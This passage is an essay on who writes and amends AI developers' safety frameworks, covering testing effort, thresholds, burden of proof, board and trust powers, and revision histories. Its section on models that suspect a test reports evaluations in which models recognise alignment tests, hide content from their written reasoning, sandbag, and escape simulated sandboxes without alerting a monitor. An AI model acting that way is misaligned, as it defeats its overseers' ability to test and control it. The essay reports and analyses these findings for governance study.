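Anthropic gives these decisions to the fewest people. Its chief executive and RSO make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on what the company may then train or release, and they inform the board and the Trust afterwards. The RSO carries out the policy from day to day and also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation", which is a collective-choice power. The board and the Trust have to approve in advance only when the company relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that its models add little to the danger other developers already create. That exception makes sense because a company in a race will find this argument especially tempting.

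At OpenAI the advisers and the decision-makers are different people, but the company's Preparedness Framework (PF) is vague about what safeguards must achieve. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of version 2, objected that the framework's sections on safeguards do not specify a level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". Leadership has to require safeguards when a model reaches a threshold, but it can also decide how good they need to be.

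What Anthropic must do depends partly on its competitors. If it has a model that could automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it must delay if necessary to match their safety. In other situations it may continue. Anthropic itself decides which situation it is in, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to tell.

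A developer can also hold back a model that its policy would let through. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic did so on November 30, 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. The company's policy reserves the freedom to do this, so the pause was an operational decision.

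### How testing effort decides the outcome

In this example with invented numbers, a model crosses the threshold for dangerous hacking ability under a developer's rule if it completes at least 40 of 100 tasks. Three teams test the same model.

| Effort | What the testers do | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Give the model each task once, with no tools | 18% | Below the threshold |
| Medium | Let the model work step by step and use ordinary tools | 31% | Below the threshold |
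| High | Also train it on similar tasks, remove its refusals and allow several attempts | 44% | Over the threshold |

If the rule doesn't specify the level of effort, whoever runs the test can change the outcome without changing the threshold. A low-effort test would flag this model only if the threshold were 18% or lower. The outcome therefore depends on the effort rule as much as on the threshold, and anyone who wants to loosen a safety rule quietly could either lower the required effort or raise the threshold.

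Extra attempts alone can make a large difference. If a model has a chance *p* of completing a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of completing the task at least once in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 0.18 and *n* = 3, this comes to about 0.45, so three attempts would raise even the low-effort score above 40%. The real gain would usually be smaller, because some tasks are too hard for the model however often it tries. But a hacker who can see whether an attack worked can keep trying, so a test that allows only one attempt may badly understate the danger.

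A rule on scores also has to account for chance. On 100 tasks, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 34% to 54% for the high-effort score of 44%, and roughly 22% to 40% for the medium-effort score of 31%. If testers must show that the model is over the threshold before anyone acts, even the high-effort result isn't conclusive. If the developer must instead show that the model is below it, the medium-effort result is borderline. So the rule has to specify who bears the burden of proof as well as the threshold.

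OpenAI put the burden of proof on itself in its August finding on Astra. It wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" critical capabilities, based on a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. It did not wait for proof that the model was over the threshold. Anthropic had adopted a similar approach in 2024, when it began to require an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold.

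Weak elicitation has also affected real tests. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and found that some tests lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model write out its reasoning, or generating several answers and keeping the best (best-of-N sampling). It had also finished its latest tests three days after a three-month deadline, and said the delay let its teams improve their elicitation. It judged it unlikely that it had seriously understated the models' abilities. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these faults, but it was judging the significance of its own errors.

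More effort may not produce a clear answer if the tests are too easy to find a model's limit, and the result then depends more on who interprets it. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release. METR chose the tasks to find an upper limit on the model's ability quickly, but could not establish one (METR, 2026). Based on the tests, earlier trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic, it still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

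### What an outside reader can do

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's own conclusions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues in eight claims that catastrophic harm from misalignment is unlikely. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. One claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The company acknowledges limits, including that models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

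On October 20, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), its review of that argument. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback but did not change their conclusions.

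Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. But they thought so mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic had also left some examples out of the public version, and these led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so anyone who read only the public version would probably have been too reassured.

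Anthropic did not have to act on METR's review. METR could not raise the standard of evidence, require better monitoring or delay a model. In Schlager and Ostrom's terms, it was an authorized user of the report, with a right to read and comment but no right of management. Its review could still change what lawmakers and Anthropic's staff and customers believe, which can influence a company that cares about its reputation.

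METR's later work shows how two informed readers can interpret the same evidence differently. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), dated November 5, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR had seen a private version of the report and extensive other data for this review. In a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR explained that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it.

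Readers outside the two organizations have little chance of settling such a disagreement. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the information could help other developers go faster. That concern is serious, since publishing research methods could speed up the race that the assessment was meant to examine. METR could at least publish its highest-level conclusions and disclose that the redactions existed.

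Anthropic's interpretation of a result also affects when it must accept an outside review. Its policy requires a full external review only if Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and redactions keep readers of the public report from judging the risk themselves. The Trust can ask for a review at other times, and it approves the choice of reviewers. But if Anthropic decides that an ambiguous result falls short of the threshold, the policy does not automatically require a review.

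Anthropic engaged the misalignment reviewers before it announced better access for outside evaluators, and they worked without that access. From October 15, six METR staff could use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk assessors. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) says that they also received company hardware and desks, and that Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) points out that the White House accord of September 2026 encourages similar steps at other developers. Such access means METR is better informed when it reads the results, but it doesn't change who makes the final decision.

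A reviewer without a vote can still be involved in changes to a report. In May 2026, METR (2026) published an original and an updated review of part of Anthropic's February risk report. In the updated review, METR accounted for changes that it expected to appear, in substance, in the public version of the report. It promised a further review if any other change affected its opinions.

### Models that suspect a test

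AI test designers have a problem that fishery inspectors do not, because a model may recognize that it is being tested. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body in the British government, tests models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one such test, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation examines what a model tends to do rather than what it can do.

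AISI found that models sometimes change their behavior depending on whether anyone is monitoring them, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). A model that suspects a test may still behave as it normally would, but a good result could also mean only that the model behaves well when it notices a test. A model could also deliberately perform below its best on tests of ability, which researchers call sandbagging.

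Testers look for such suspicion partly by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but this method is becoming less dependable. AISI gave models mathematics problems to solve without writing out their working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for the best earlier model. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only under explicit instructions and gave no figures for ordinary use. If a future model can suspect a test without writing it down, the 96% could fall even if the model is no less suspicious.

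In another experiment, AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a model can reach. A monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. An unidentified model code-named DERWENT reached 32%. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. AISI tested a version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off.

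These percentages leave out the episodes in which a model refused to try. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of episodes, so its 45% rate of undetected escape becomes about 16% of all episodes (0.45 × 0.36). The 45% figure is the right measure of what the model can do once it tries, and the 16% figure is how often it escaped undetected in this experiment. A rule with a 20% threshold would give opposite results depending on which figure it used, so the person who chooses what to count can matter as much as the person who sets the threshold.

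In May 2026, AISI warned that the means of overseeing AI were likely to erode. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that some of them were weakening faster than the institute had anticipated. A scenario that worked on one model may be obvious as a test to the next, so testers need to replace their scenarios often and keep the details confidential. If a rule fixed the exact test for a year, the test could easily end up measuring how well models recognize it.

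### Is test design a technical matter?

One view is that test design is technical work and belongs with the staff who do it. Anthropic's experience supports this. The first version of its policy required its board to approve tests in advance. In 2024 the company dropped this requirement because its most accurate tests changed too often for prior approval to be practical. It also argued that predefined tests may miss new risks or trigger warnings too early. A board that meets a few times a year can't tell whether an engineer has written a good prompt, and asking it to approve one may only add delay.

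Anthropic also found that its three-month interval between full assessments led teams to put frequent testing ahead of more thorough testing and better methods. It therefore lengthened the interval to six months of accumulated improvements to a model, or a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training scale. People who did not do the tests could easily have seen this as just loosening the rule, though the staff had a sensible reason for it.

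The opposing view is that test design belongs to collective choice, and outsiders should take part in it, because it determines how much risk they bear. Any test can miss a dangerous ability or raise a false alarm. A false alarm mainly hurts the developer by causing a delay, while a missed ability can harm people who never agreed to the test. In the illustrative example, moving from high effort to medium effort leads to release instead of delay, even though the model the public faces is the same. Ostrom's third principle, that people affected by operational rules should be able to take part in changing them, also supports this view.

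Outsiders have further reason for concern because, as Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Developers report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on them. Cotra concludes that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgment. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated research, but admitted that ruling out that capability with confidence required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

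Ostrom's levels settle only part of this dispute. An engineer who sets the standard level of effort for all future tests makes a collective choice, like the engineer who edits an alarm's sensitivity. But the levels do not determine who ought to make that rule. The case for including outsiders also depends on accepting that people who bear a risk should have a say in it, and that they can contribute without making the tests worse.

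The technical view is strongest on the choice of tasks and prompts. If two hacking tasks are equally difficult and realistic, the choice between them doesn't change anyone's risk, and the staff will choose better than a committee. The view is much weaker on the level of effort, the threshold and the burden of proof. Experts can show that another month of elicitation would probably raise a score by ten points, but their expertise can't settle whether the public should accept the risk of skipping that month. Anthropic seems to accept some of this for the long run. Its policy suggests that third parties should probably determine which safety arguments are adequate, because developers may disagree widely about what makes a good one.

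### Delegation within fixed bounds

As a middle course, the people who make collective choices could set limits and let the staff design tests within them. For the hacking test, a rule could name the kind of attacker that testers must imitate and set a minimum number of attempts. It could also require testers to remove the model's refusals and to show, with a stated level of confidence, that the model is below 40%. The staff would choose the tasks, tools and prompts, and could replace them overnight if a model began to recognize them. These choices would be operational as long as they stayed within the limits.

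Anthropic's earlier policy shows how such limits can fail. It specified that testers should use 1% of compute for elicitation and leave a sixfold safety margin, so that a warning would come well before further scaling made a model dangerous. In one area the tests were not designed to establish that margin, and the company's techniques could not predict it with confidence. In 2024 the company replaced these numbers with more general requirements, including that testers match the expected efforts of potential adversaries and estimate informally how further scaling would change the results.

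Matching an adversary is a better limit than a fixed share of compute because it stays relevant when methods improve. But it is harder to check, since two testers could disagree about how patient or well funded the adversary is, and one who prefers a lower score could assume a weaker adversary. Writing down the adversary's budget, skills and time would reduce that freedom without dictating the test. The current policy promises "significant effort" in investigating the case for risk, which gives testers far more discretion.

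It would also help to let staff make a test more demanding immediately but require approval to make it less demanding. They could then respond quickly to a new elicitation technique, but a team under deadline couldn't loosen the standard on its own. Some changes would be hard to classify, since making a test more realistic may also lower the score. Whoever set the limits should decide those cases.

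Someone also has to check that the staff keep within the limits. Anthropic's policy provides for an outside review, about once a year, of whether the company followed its main procedural commitments, but not of whether the outcomes were sound. Reviewers could confirm that testers made the required number of attempts, but too late to affect most releases. Evaluators with continuous access could check sooner, and they could see confidential tasks without publishing them. That would answer one objection to involving outsiders, which is that public tests would soon end up in training data.

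This kind of delegation can protect a developer's leadership from careless or hurried testing, but how much it protects everyone else depends on who sets the limits. Insiders set them at all three developers, so a more precise rule on effort would bind the testing staff without giving the public more say in the risk it bears.

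## Who may rewrite a developer's own safety framework

Staff test models within limits that their superiors can change. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the executives who apply the safety framework to each model also help change it. How much the framework restrains these executives depends on who else must approve changes.

### How each developer amends its framework

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with the LTBT", the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust must therefore be consulted but cannot veto a change. Anthropic must publish the new version on or before the day it takes effect and record the differences in a changelog. Because a new version may take effect the day it is published, outsiders may have no chance to object before a change applies.

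OpenAI's executives decide whether to change its Preparedness Framework, after the Safety Advisory Group reviews the proposed changes and makes a recommendation. They decide on safeguards for a particular model in the same way. According to OpenAI, the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the executives' decisions on safeguards. OpenAI covers its legal duties in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has its own update and approval process. In principle, OpenAI could therefore drop a practice that goes beyond the law without changing the document it wrote for regulators.

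Google DeepMind has said it expects to keep revising its framework as it learns more about the risks. It leaves those revisions, like the approval of safety cases, to people inside Google. California law requires all three developers to at least publish any material change and a justification within 30 days.

Anthropic's procedure is the strictest of the three on paper, because its executives cannot change the framework without the board's approval. But the two people who propose changes also approve models for release, so the board is the main check on changes they want. How effective that check is depends on who the directors are.

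### Who chooses the people who approve a change

The power to appoint directors is constitutional in Ostrom's sense because it determines who takes part in making the rules. At Anthropic, most of this power belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the lawyers who designed the Trust, explains that the trustees would gain the power to elect a majority of the board over time. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who have no financial stake in the company and can remove the directors they select.

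The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. In 2026 the Trust appointed Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair (Anthropic (2026)). The other trustees in October were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank and a Harvard physicist, and one seat was empty. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the Trust looked to him like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Safety expertise matters when the safety policy changes, because a trustee has to understand what a technical amendment does to question it.

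An empty board seat can also weaken the Trust. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), describes the board as it stood in early October, before the company sold shares to the public. The Trust was entitled to fill four of the seven seats, but one of them was vacant, leaving three directors elected by the Trust and three by stockholders. In a tie, the chief executive had the deciding vote, provided he was a director and had no conflict of interest. Dario Amodei, the chief executive and a stockholder-elected director, could therefore have proposed a change to the safety policy and passed it with the votes of the other two stockholder-elected directors, even if all three Trust-elected directors opposed it. There is no sign that this happened.

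Anthropic's founders gained further power when the company went public in November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the sale, gives a company owned by the seven founders a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of every director whom the Trust does not choose. If the founders cannot reach a majority on how to use the share, its votes are cast in the same proportions as those of the public's shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The share lapses once the founders' company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

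It is less clear how secure the Trust itself is. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an earlier critique, objected that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the Trust under terms that Anthropic had not published. In October, loops found no such power in the company's certificate of incorporation and inferred that it must be in the unpublished trust agreement. After reading the S-1, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Employees other than the founders receive a class of shares that vote only on limited matters. If Mowshowitz is right, the people with the deepest authority over the safety policy work at the company, although the founders cannot use it alone.

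In October, the members of the Anthropic board's safety and risk committee were Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, both elected by the Trust (KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*). But Daniela Amodei, the company's president and Dario's sister, sits on the board's nominations committee. Nasdaq rules would normally bar her from that role because they require independent directors. Anthropic is exempt because the Trust, which is meant to check the executives, has enough power over the board to make it a "controlled company".

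OpenAI has no equivalent of the Trust inside the company. Since its reorganization in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, has appointed the company's directors. OpenAI (2025) reported that its Safety and Security Committee, formed in May 2024, can delay a major release until the committee's safety concerns are resolved. This gives the committee a direct power over individual models that Anthropic's Trust lacks, though the Trust has a formal right to be consulted on changes to the policy. Google DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, has the final say over DeepMind, and Alphabet's founders have long held most of the stockholder votes.

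### The revision record

The table below lists the public versions of the three frameworks, with OpenAI's announced rewrite.

| Developer | Date | Version | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 19, 2023 | 1.0 | First version, with a commitment to pause |
| Anthropic | October 15, 2024 | 2.0 | Replaces fixed tests with a broader argument about capability; adds an AI research threshold; revises internal governance |
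| Anthropic | March 31, 2025 | 2.1 | Adds a weapons threshold; drops a duty to define the next level's tests in advance |
| Anthropic | May 14, 2025 | 2.2 | Excludes more kinds of insider from a security standard |
| Anthropic | February 24, 2026 | 3.0 | Rewrites the policy and drops the unilateral commitment to pause |
| Anthropic | April 2, 2026 | 3.1 | Clarifies the AI research threshold and the freedom to pause |
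| Anthropic | April 29, 2026 | 3.2 | Lets the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| Anthropic | May 26, 2026 | 3.3 | Revises a weapons threshold and the rules for updates between risk reports |
| Anthropic | July 8, 2026 | 3.4 | Revises the AI research threshold, staff access to reports and disclosure of redactions |
| OpenAI | December 18, 2023 | Beta | First version |
| OpenAI | April 15, 2025 | 2 | Revises the areas of risk and adds a clause about rivals |
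| OpenAI | August 18, 2026 | Rewrite announced | New text in preparation |
| Google DeepMind | May 17, 2024 | 1.0 | First version |
| Google DeepMind | February 4, 2025 | 2.0 | Adds recommended levels of security |
| Google DeepMind | September 22, 2025 | 3.0 | Adds a threshold for harmful manipulation |
| Google DeepMind | April 17, 2026 | 3.1 | Current version |

Anthropic made its first three revisions over about 20 months and its latest five in less than five months. OpenAI was still using its 2025 version when it classified Astra on September 1, 2026. Anthropic has the hardest revision procedure but has revised its framework most often, so the number of revisions is a poor measure of how hard a framework is to change.

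This is partly because the texts leave different amounts to interpretation. Anthropic's early versions specified intervals between tests and amounts of compute, so Anthropic had to amend the text when those figures turned out to be inconvenient or wrong. Many different safeguards can satisfy OpenAI's duty to "sufficiently minimize" a risk, so OpenAI can change them without amending its framework. A vague framework can therefore look stable while the working rules under it change.

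Ostrom proposed that deeper rules are usually harder to change, and Anthropic's amendment clause supports this. Since the policy's first version, the board has had to approve changes after consulting the Trust. None of the eight revisions altered this requirement, although seven changed thresholds, tests or safeguards. GovAI similarly notes that procedural commitments, such as having an RSO, carried over from the first version through version 2.2.

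Other oversight rules, however, changed easily. The Trust gained its powers over outside reviews only two months after the February 2026 rewrite. Those powers are in the same document as the thresholds, and the board can amend both in the same way. In a village, users may need a different meeting or a higher authority to change a deeper rule. Deeper rules lose that extra protection when a company puts them in the same document as lower-level rules, under a single amendment clause.

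Anthropic's certificate of incorporation is harder to amend than its safety policy. Converting the Trust's special share into ordinary stock requires the Trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes of stockholders, according to loops. Yet Anthropic amended the certificate in September 2026 and again for its share offering, while the safety policy stayed at version 3.4 from July into December. Within two years, OpenAI created its safety committee and reorganized the whole company while revising its safety framework once. Rules that are hard to amend can still change often if the people who must consent have a strong reason to do so, such as a large share sale.

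Working arrangements can also change without an amendment. OpenAI's first framework gave a Preparedness team the job of maintaining it and recommending changes to the Safety Advisory Group (OpenAI). In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded that team in July. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The facts are unsettled, but whoever manages the team can influence which amendments leadership sees, without editing the clause on who approves them.

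### The owner as rule-maker

In her second chapter, Ostrom summarizes how economists explain the firm. An entrepreneur sees that several people could earn more by coordinating their work, and offers each a contract. Those who accept give up some control over what they do in exchange for pay. The entrepreneur then sets the rules, monitors the work and can dismiss anyone who breaks the rules. After paying everyone, the entrepreneur keeps the profit or bears the loss.

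The owner's threats are believable because the owner has the right to the profit. A worker who breaks a useful rule costs the owner money, so the owner has reason to catch and punish the worker. Ostrom contrasts this theory with the situation of fishers who have no owner above them and have to work out for themselves who will write the rules, why anyone should believe promises to follow them, and who will monitor compliance.

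The theory explains how a developer can get its engineers to follow a safety framework, but it gives much less reason to expect the owner to follow one. If a required test delays a profitable release, the person who would normally punish the breach is the one who gains from it. In Ostrom's summary, competition pushes the owner to run the firm efficiently. But competition may also push an AI developer to shorten its tests, and Anthropic warns of a race in which the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

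An owner can also avoid breaking a rule by changing it. Let *d* be the cost of the delay that a rule requires, *b* the expected cost of breaking the rule, and *a* the cost of amending it. These costs include lost reputation and staff as well as money. A developer that acts only on these costs will follow the rule if

*d* < *a* and *d* < *b*.

A heavy penalty for breaking a rule restrains the people who can rewrite it only if rewriting it is also costly. Suppose following a rule would cost a developer $300 million in delay, breaking it would cost $500 million, and amending it would cost $100 million. The developer will amend the rule, and raising the cost of a breach to $5 billion won't change that, because amending is still the cheapest option.

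This limits what some of Anthropic's internal checks can do. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and a report about the RSO goes to at least one board member. Anthropic also promises to protect people who report breaches, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. These measures make a breach riskier. But once the board removes a requirement, ignoring it is no longer a breach that staff can report, though they can still object to the removal or resign.

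The Trust addresses the problem more directly. Its trustees choose most of the directors but hold no equity, so they do not share in the profit from a faster release. The founders do, because each holds about 240 million ordinary shares, according to Lichtenberg, although each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. The separation would be stronger if the Trust had to approve changes to the policy, because at present the Trust relies on directors who may disagree with it.

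### Anthropic's commitment to pause

In 2024 Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. The commitment did not depend on what other developers did.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that commitment in February. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says the company "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops while others continue, the less careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

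In Crawford and Ostrom's grammar, the old text was a "must not" rule that prohibited Anthropic from proceeding without adequate safeguards. The new text keeps a duty to delay in some competitive situations and otherwise says that Anthropic "may" pause. Anthropic made this permission explicit in April, noting that the February version already allowed it to pause. It used the permission in November to hold back new models from general release. Under a "may" rule, the executives decide each time, so the November pause does not oblige Anthropic to pause again in similar circumstances.

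The rewrite also added requirements that Anthropic publish a risk report every three to six months and maintain a roadmap of safety goals. The roadmap's goals are "not hard commitments", but the company promises to grade its own progress publicly. These duties make its reasoning easier to examine, but they do not replace a promise to stop, because Anthropic could candidly report a serious risk and then continue.

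Anthropic's argument about unilateral pauses is serious, and a rule that makes the world less safe is not worth keeping. But the old commitment would have hurt Anthropic most if rivals moved ahead, which was the situation the company feared. By removing the commitment before that happened, Anthropic avoided being accused of abandoning a promise in the middle of a crisis. It also gave up a commitment that might have helped persuade rivals to make similar ones.

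### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI dealt with the same worry by writing an exception in advance. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

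The clause is a collective-choice rule because it sets when and how leadership may change an operational requirement. Its main advantage is that outsiders know the conditions before OpenAI has a particular model to release. They can compare a later adjustment with those conditions and ask for the evidence. But OpenAI decides whether the conditions hold, and it has wide discretion in judging overall risk.

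The clause also ties OpenAI's requirements to the least careful developer that qualifies. Suppose protection were scored from 0 to 100, with OpenAI at 80 and its rivals at 75, 70 and 40. If the rival at 40 released a dangerous system, the comparison with that rival would allow OpenAI to drop to anything above 40, even with two other developers at 70 or more. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this, and it may not prevent much, because when a dangerous system is already available, each additional one can appear to add little risk.

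Anthropic's policy also contains a commitment that allows a careful competitor to raise Anthropic's standard, unlike OpenAI's rival clause, which only allows a careless competitor to lower OpenAI's. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has adopted a significantly better safeguard, and it could do the same at similar or lower cost, it must make a significant effort to match it. Anthropic does not promise to delay a model while it does so.

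### Were the early rules only guesses?

Developers defend frequent revision by pointing out that nobody had written such rules before. When Anthropic issued version 3.0, it said that more than two years of experience had taught it about the policy's benefits and shortcomings. Alanya's fishers also needed more than a decade of trial and error to work out their rules, and unlike their fishing sites, AI models become more capable every few months.

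The record supports this defence where the rules concern measurement. The first policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help as grounds for stronger safeguards. In 2024 Anthropic decided that this ability, at the level first set, did not justify them, and made it a trigger for further testing. In 2026 readers pointed out that the policy's phrase about compressing two years of AI progress into one could refer to either faster progress in AI or more productive researchers. These are very different, since doubling researchers' productivity need not double the rate of progress. Anthropic corrected the wording within six weeks of the rewrite.

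Rigid text can also lead staff to change the working rule before the written one. In its 2024 review, Anthropic disclosed that it had replaced the placeholder tasks its policy specified for testing autonomy. The policy was ambiguous, and on one reading it required an amendment first. Anthropic believed the new tasks were better, and removed the ambiguity in the next version. The staff may well have been right about the tasks, but they had resolved an unclear question about their own authority in their own favor.

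If revisions only corrected honest guesses, one would expect some to tighten the rules and others to loosen them. Anthropic's revisions have done both. It tightened the rules by adding thresholds in 2024 and 2025, strengthening the Trust's role in outside reviews in April 2026, and requiring itself to disclose redactions that July. It loosened them by excluding more insiders from a security standard and by requiring that fully unredacted risk reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance.

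The defence explains the February 2026 change less well. Anthropic had learned that its lists of required controls were too rigid, which was a good reason to replace them with a general standard of argument. It could have done that and still kept its promise to stop when the argument failed. It dropped the promise because of a judgment about competitors, but it was already obvious in 2023 that rivals might not stop. The first version may have been too optimistic about them, but that was a strategic error that better testing methods would not have revealed.

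### Changes made close to a release

A developer can follow its amendment procedure exactly and still change a rule to suit a model it is about to release. Board approval therefore does not show whether the change altered what the developer could do with that model. Determining that usually requires knowing how the model would have fared under the old rule.

On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which protects model weights from theft. The standard already excluded theft by highly sophisticated insiders working under the influence of a state, and the revision excluded theft by sophisticated insiders in general. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard. Anthropic argued that the relevant weapons threat involved large numbers of people with access to an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result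 from a way around the safeguards than from theft by one of a few employees. The argument is plausible, but the company made the standard easier to meet just before it first had to meet it, and outsiders cannot tell whether the release would otherwise have been delayed.

The July 2026 revision raises a similar question, because it changed the threshold for automated AI research, which helps determine when Anthropic must commission a full outside review. The revision clarified that a model does not cross the threshold merely because AI tools have greatly accelerated research, if overall progress is constant or slowing. Anthropic explained that it wanted the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, which had proved hard to define. That may be the whole explanation, but it redefined a condition for compulsory review in the same month that, in METR's later view, its models may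 already have passed the early warning threshold.

OpenAI handled the timing better with Astra. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported the planned rewrite in August. On September 1, OpenAI still classified Astra under the existing text and gave it the most serious rating, without waiting for a new definition that might have produced a lower rating. OpenAI could still choose weaker safeguards in the new text, but anyone can compare them with the old requirements.

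Developers could make this order a rule, as sports leagues do, and apply a looser requirement only to models whose training begins after the change. The drawback is that a mistaken requirement could delay a model for months without making anyone safer, and developers now train new models almost continuously. Anthropic could allow exceptions with the Trust's consent, which would give the trustees a vote on the amendments most likely to serve a pending release.

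## Rules that developers write together

Rivals can place little reliance on a safety framework that its developer can rewrite alone. If Google knew that Anthropic needed other companies' consent to shorten a test, Google would have less reason to fear that testing carefully would make it fall behind. Only a rule that binds several developers could provide that assurance, and somebody would need the power to make it. Developers have founded or signed several joint arrangements since 2023, but few include any way to make such a rule.

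### Promises and procedures

Suppose six developers sign a statement that each will test its models for biological risks before release. Signing is a collective choice, but it may be the only one they make. A year later, one asks whether use inside the company counts as a release, another wants to add tests for hacking, and a seventh company asks to sign. If the six never agreed on who decides these questions, each will decide for itself.

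Developers have a collective-choice level among themselves when a standing procedure settles who decides, but not when they have only signed the same promises. The procedure can be as informal as the Alanya fishers' September meeting, as long as developers know when they will meet, who may come and how a decision takes effect.

The table below compares five arrangements. The last two follow the model of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for US brokerage firms while a federal agency supervises it.

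| Arrangement | Who belongs | Who votes | What it has produced | What happens to a member that breaks its rules | Standing procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum, 2023 | Developers that meet its criteria | An executive board leads it | Research, recommended practices and an agreement to share information | No announced penalty | Yes, but mainly for recommendations |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 20 companies | Nobody | One set of promises | Public criticism | None |
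| White House accord, September 2026 | Six companies | No voting rule; companies agree with officials | Four layers of controls, and deadlines | Public criticism | A promise to meet regularly |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI, planned | Three founders; other members undecided | Not announced | Nothing yet | Not announced | Yes, if it opens as planned |
| FINRA-style body with federal oversight, proposed | Not settled | Not settled | A draft executive order | Not settled | Yes, if the government had created it |

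### The Frontier Model Forum

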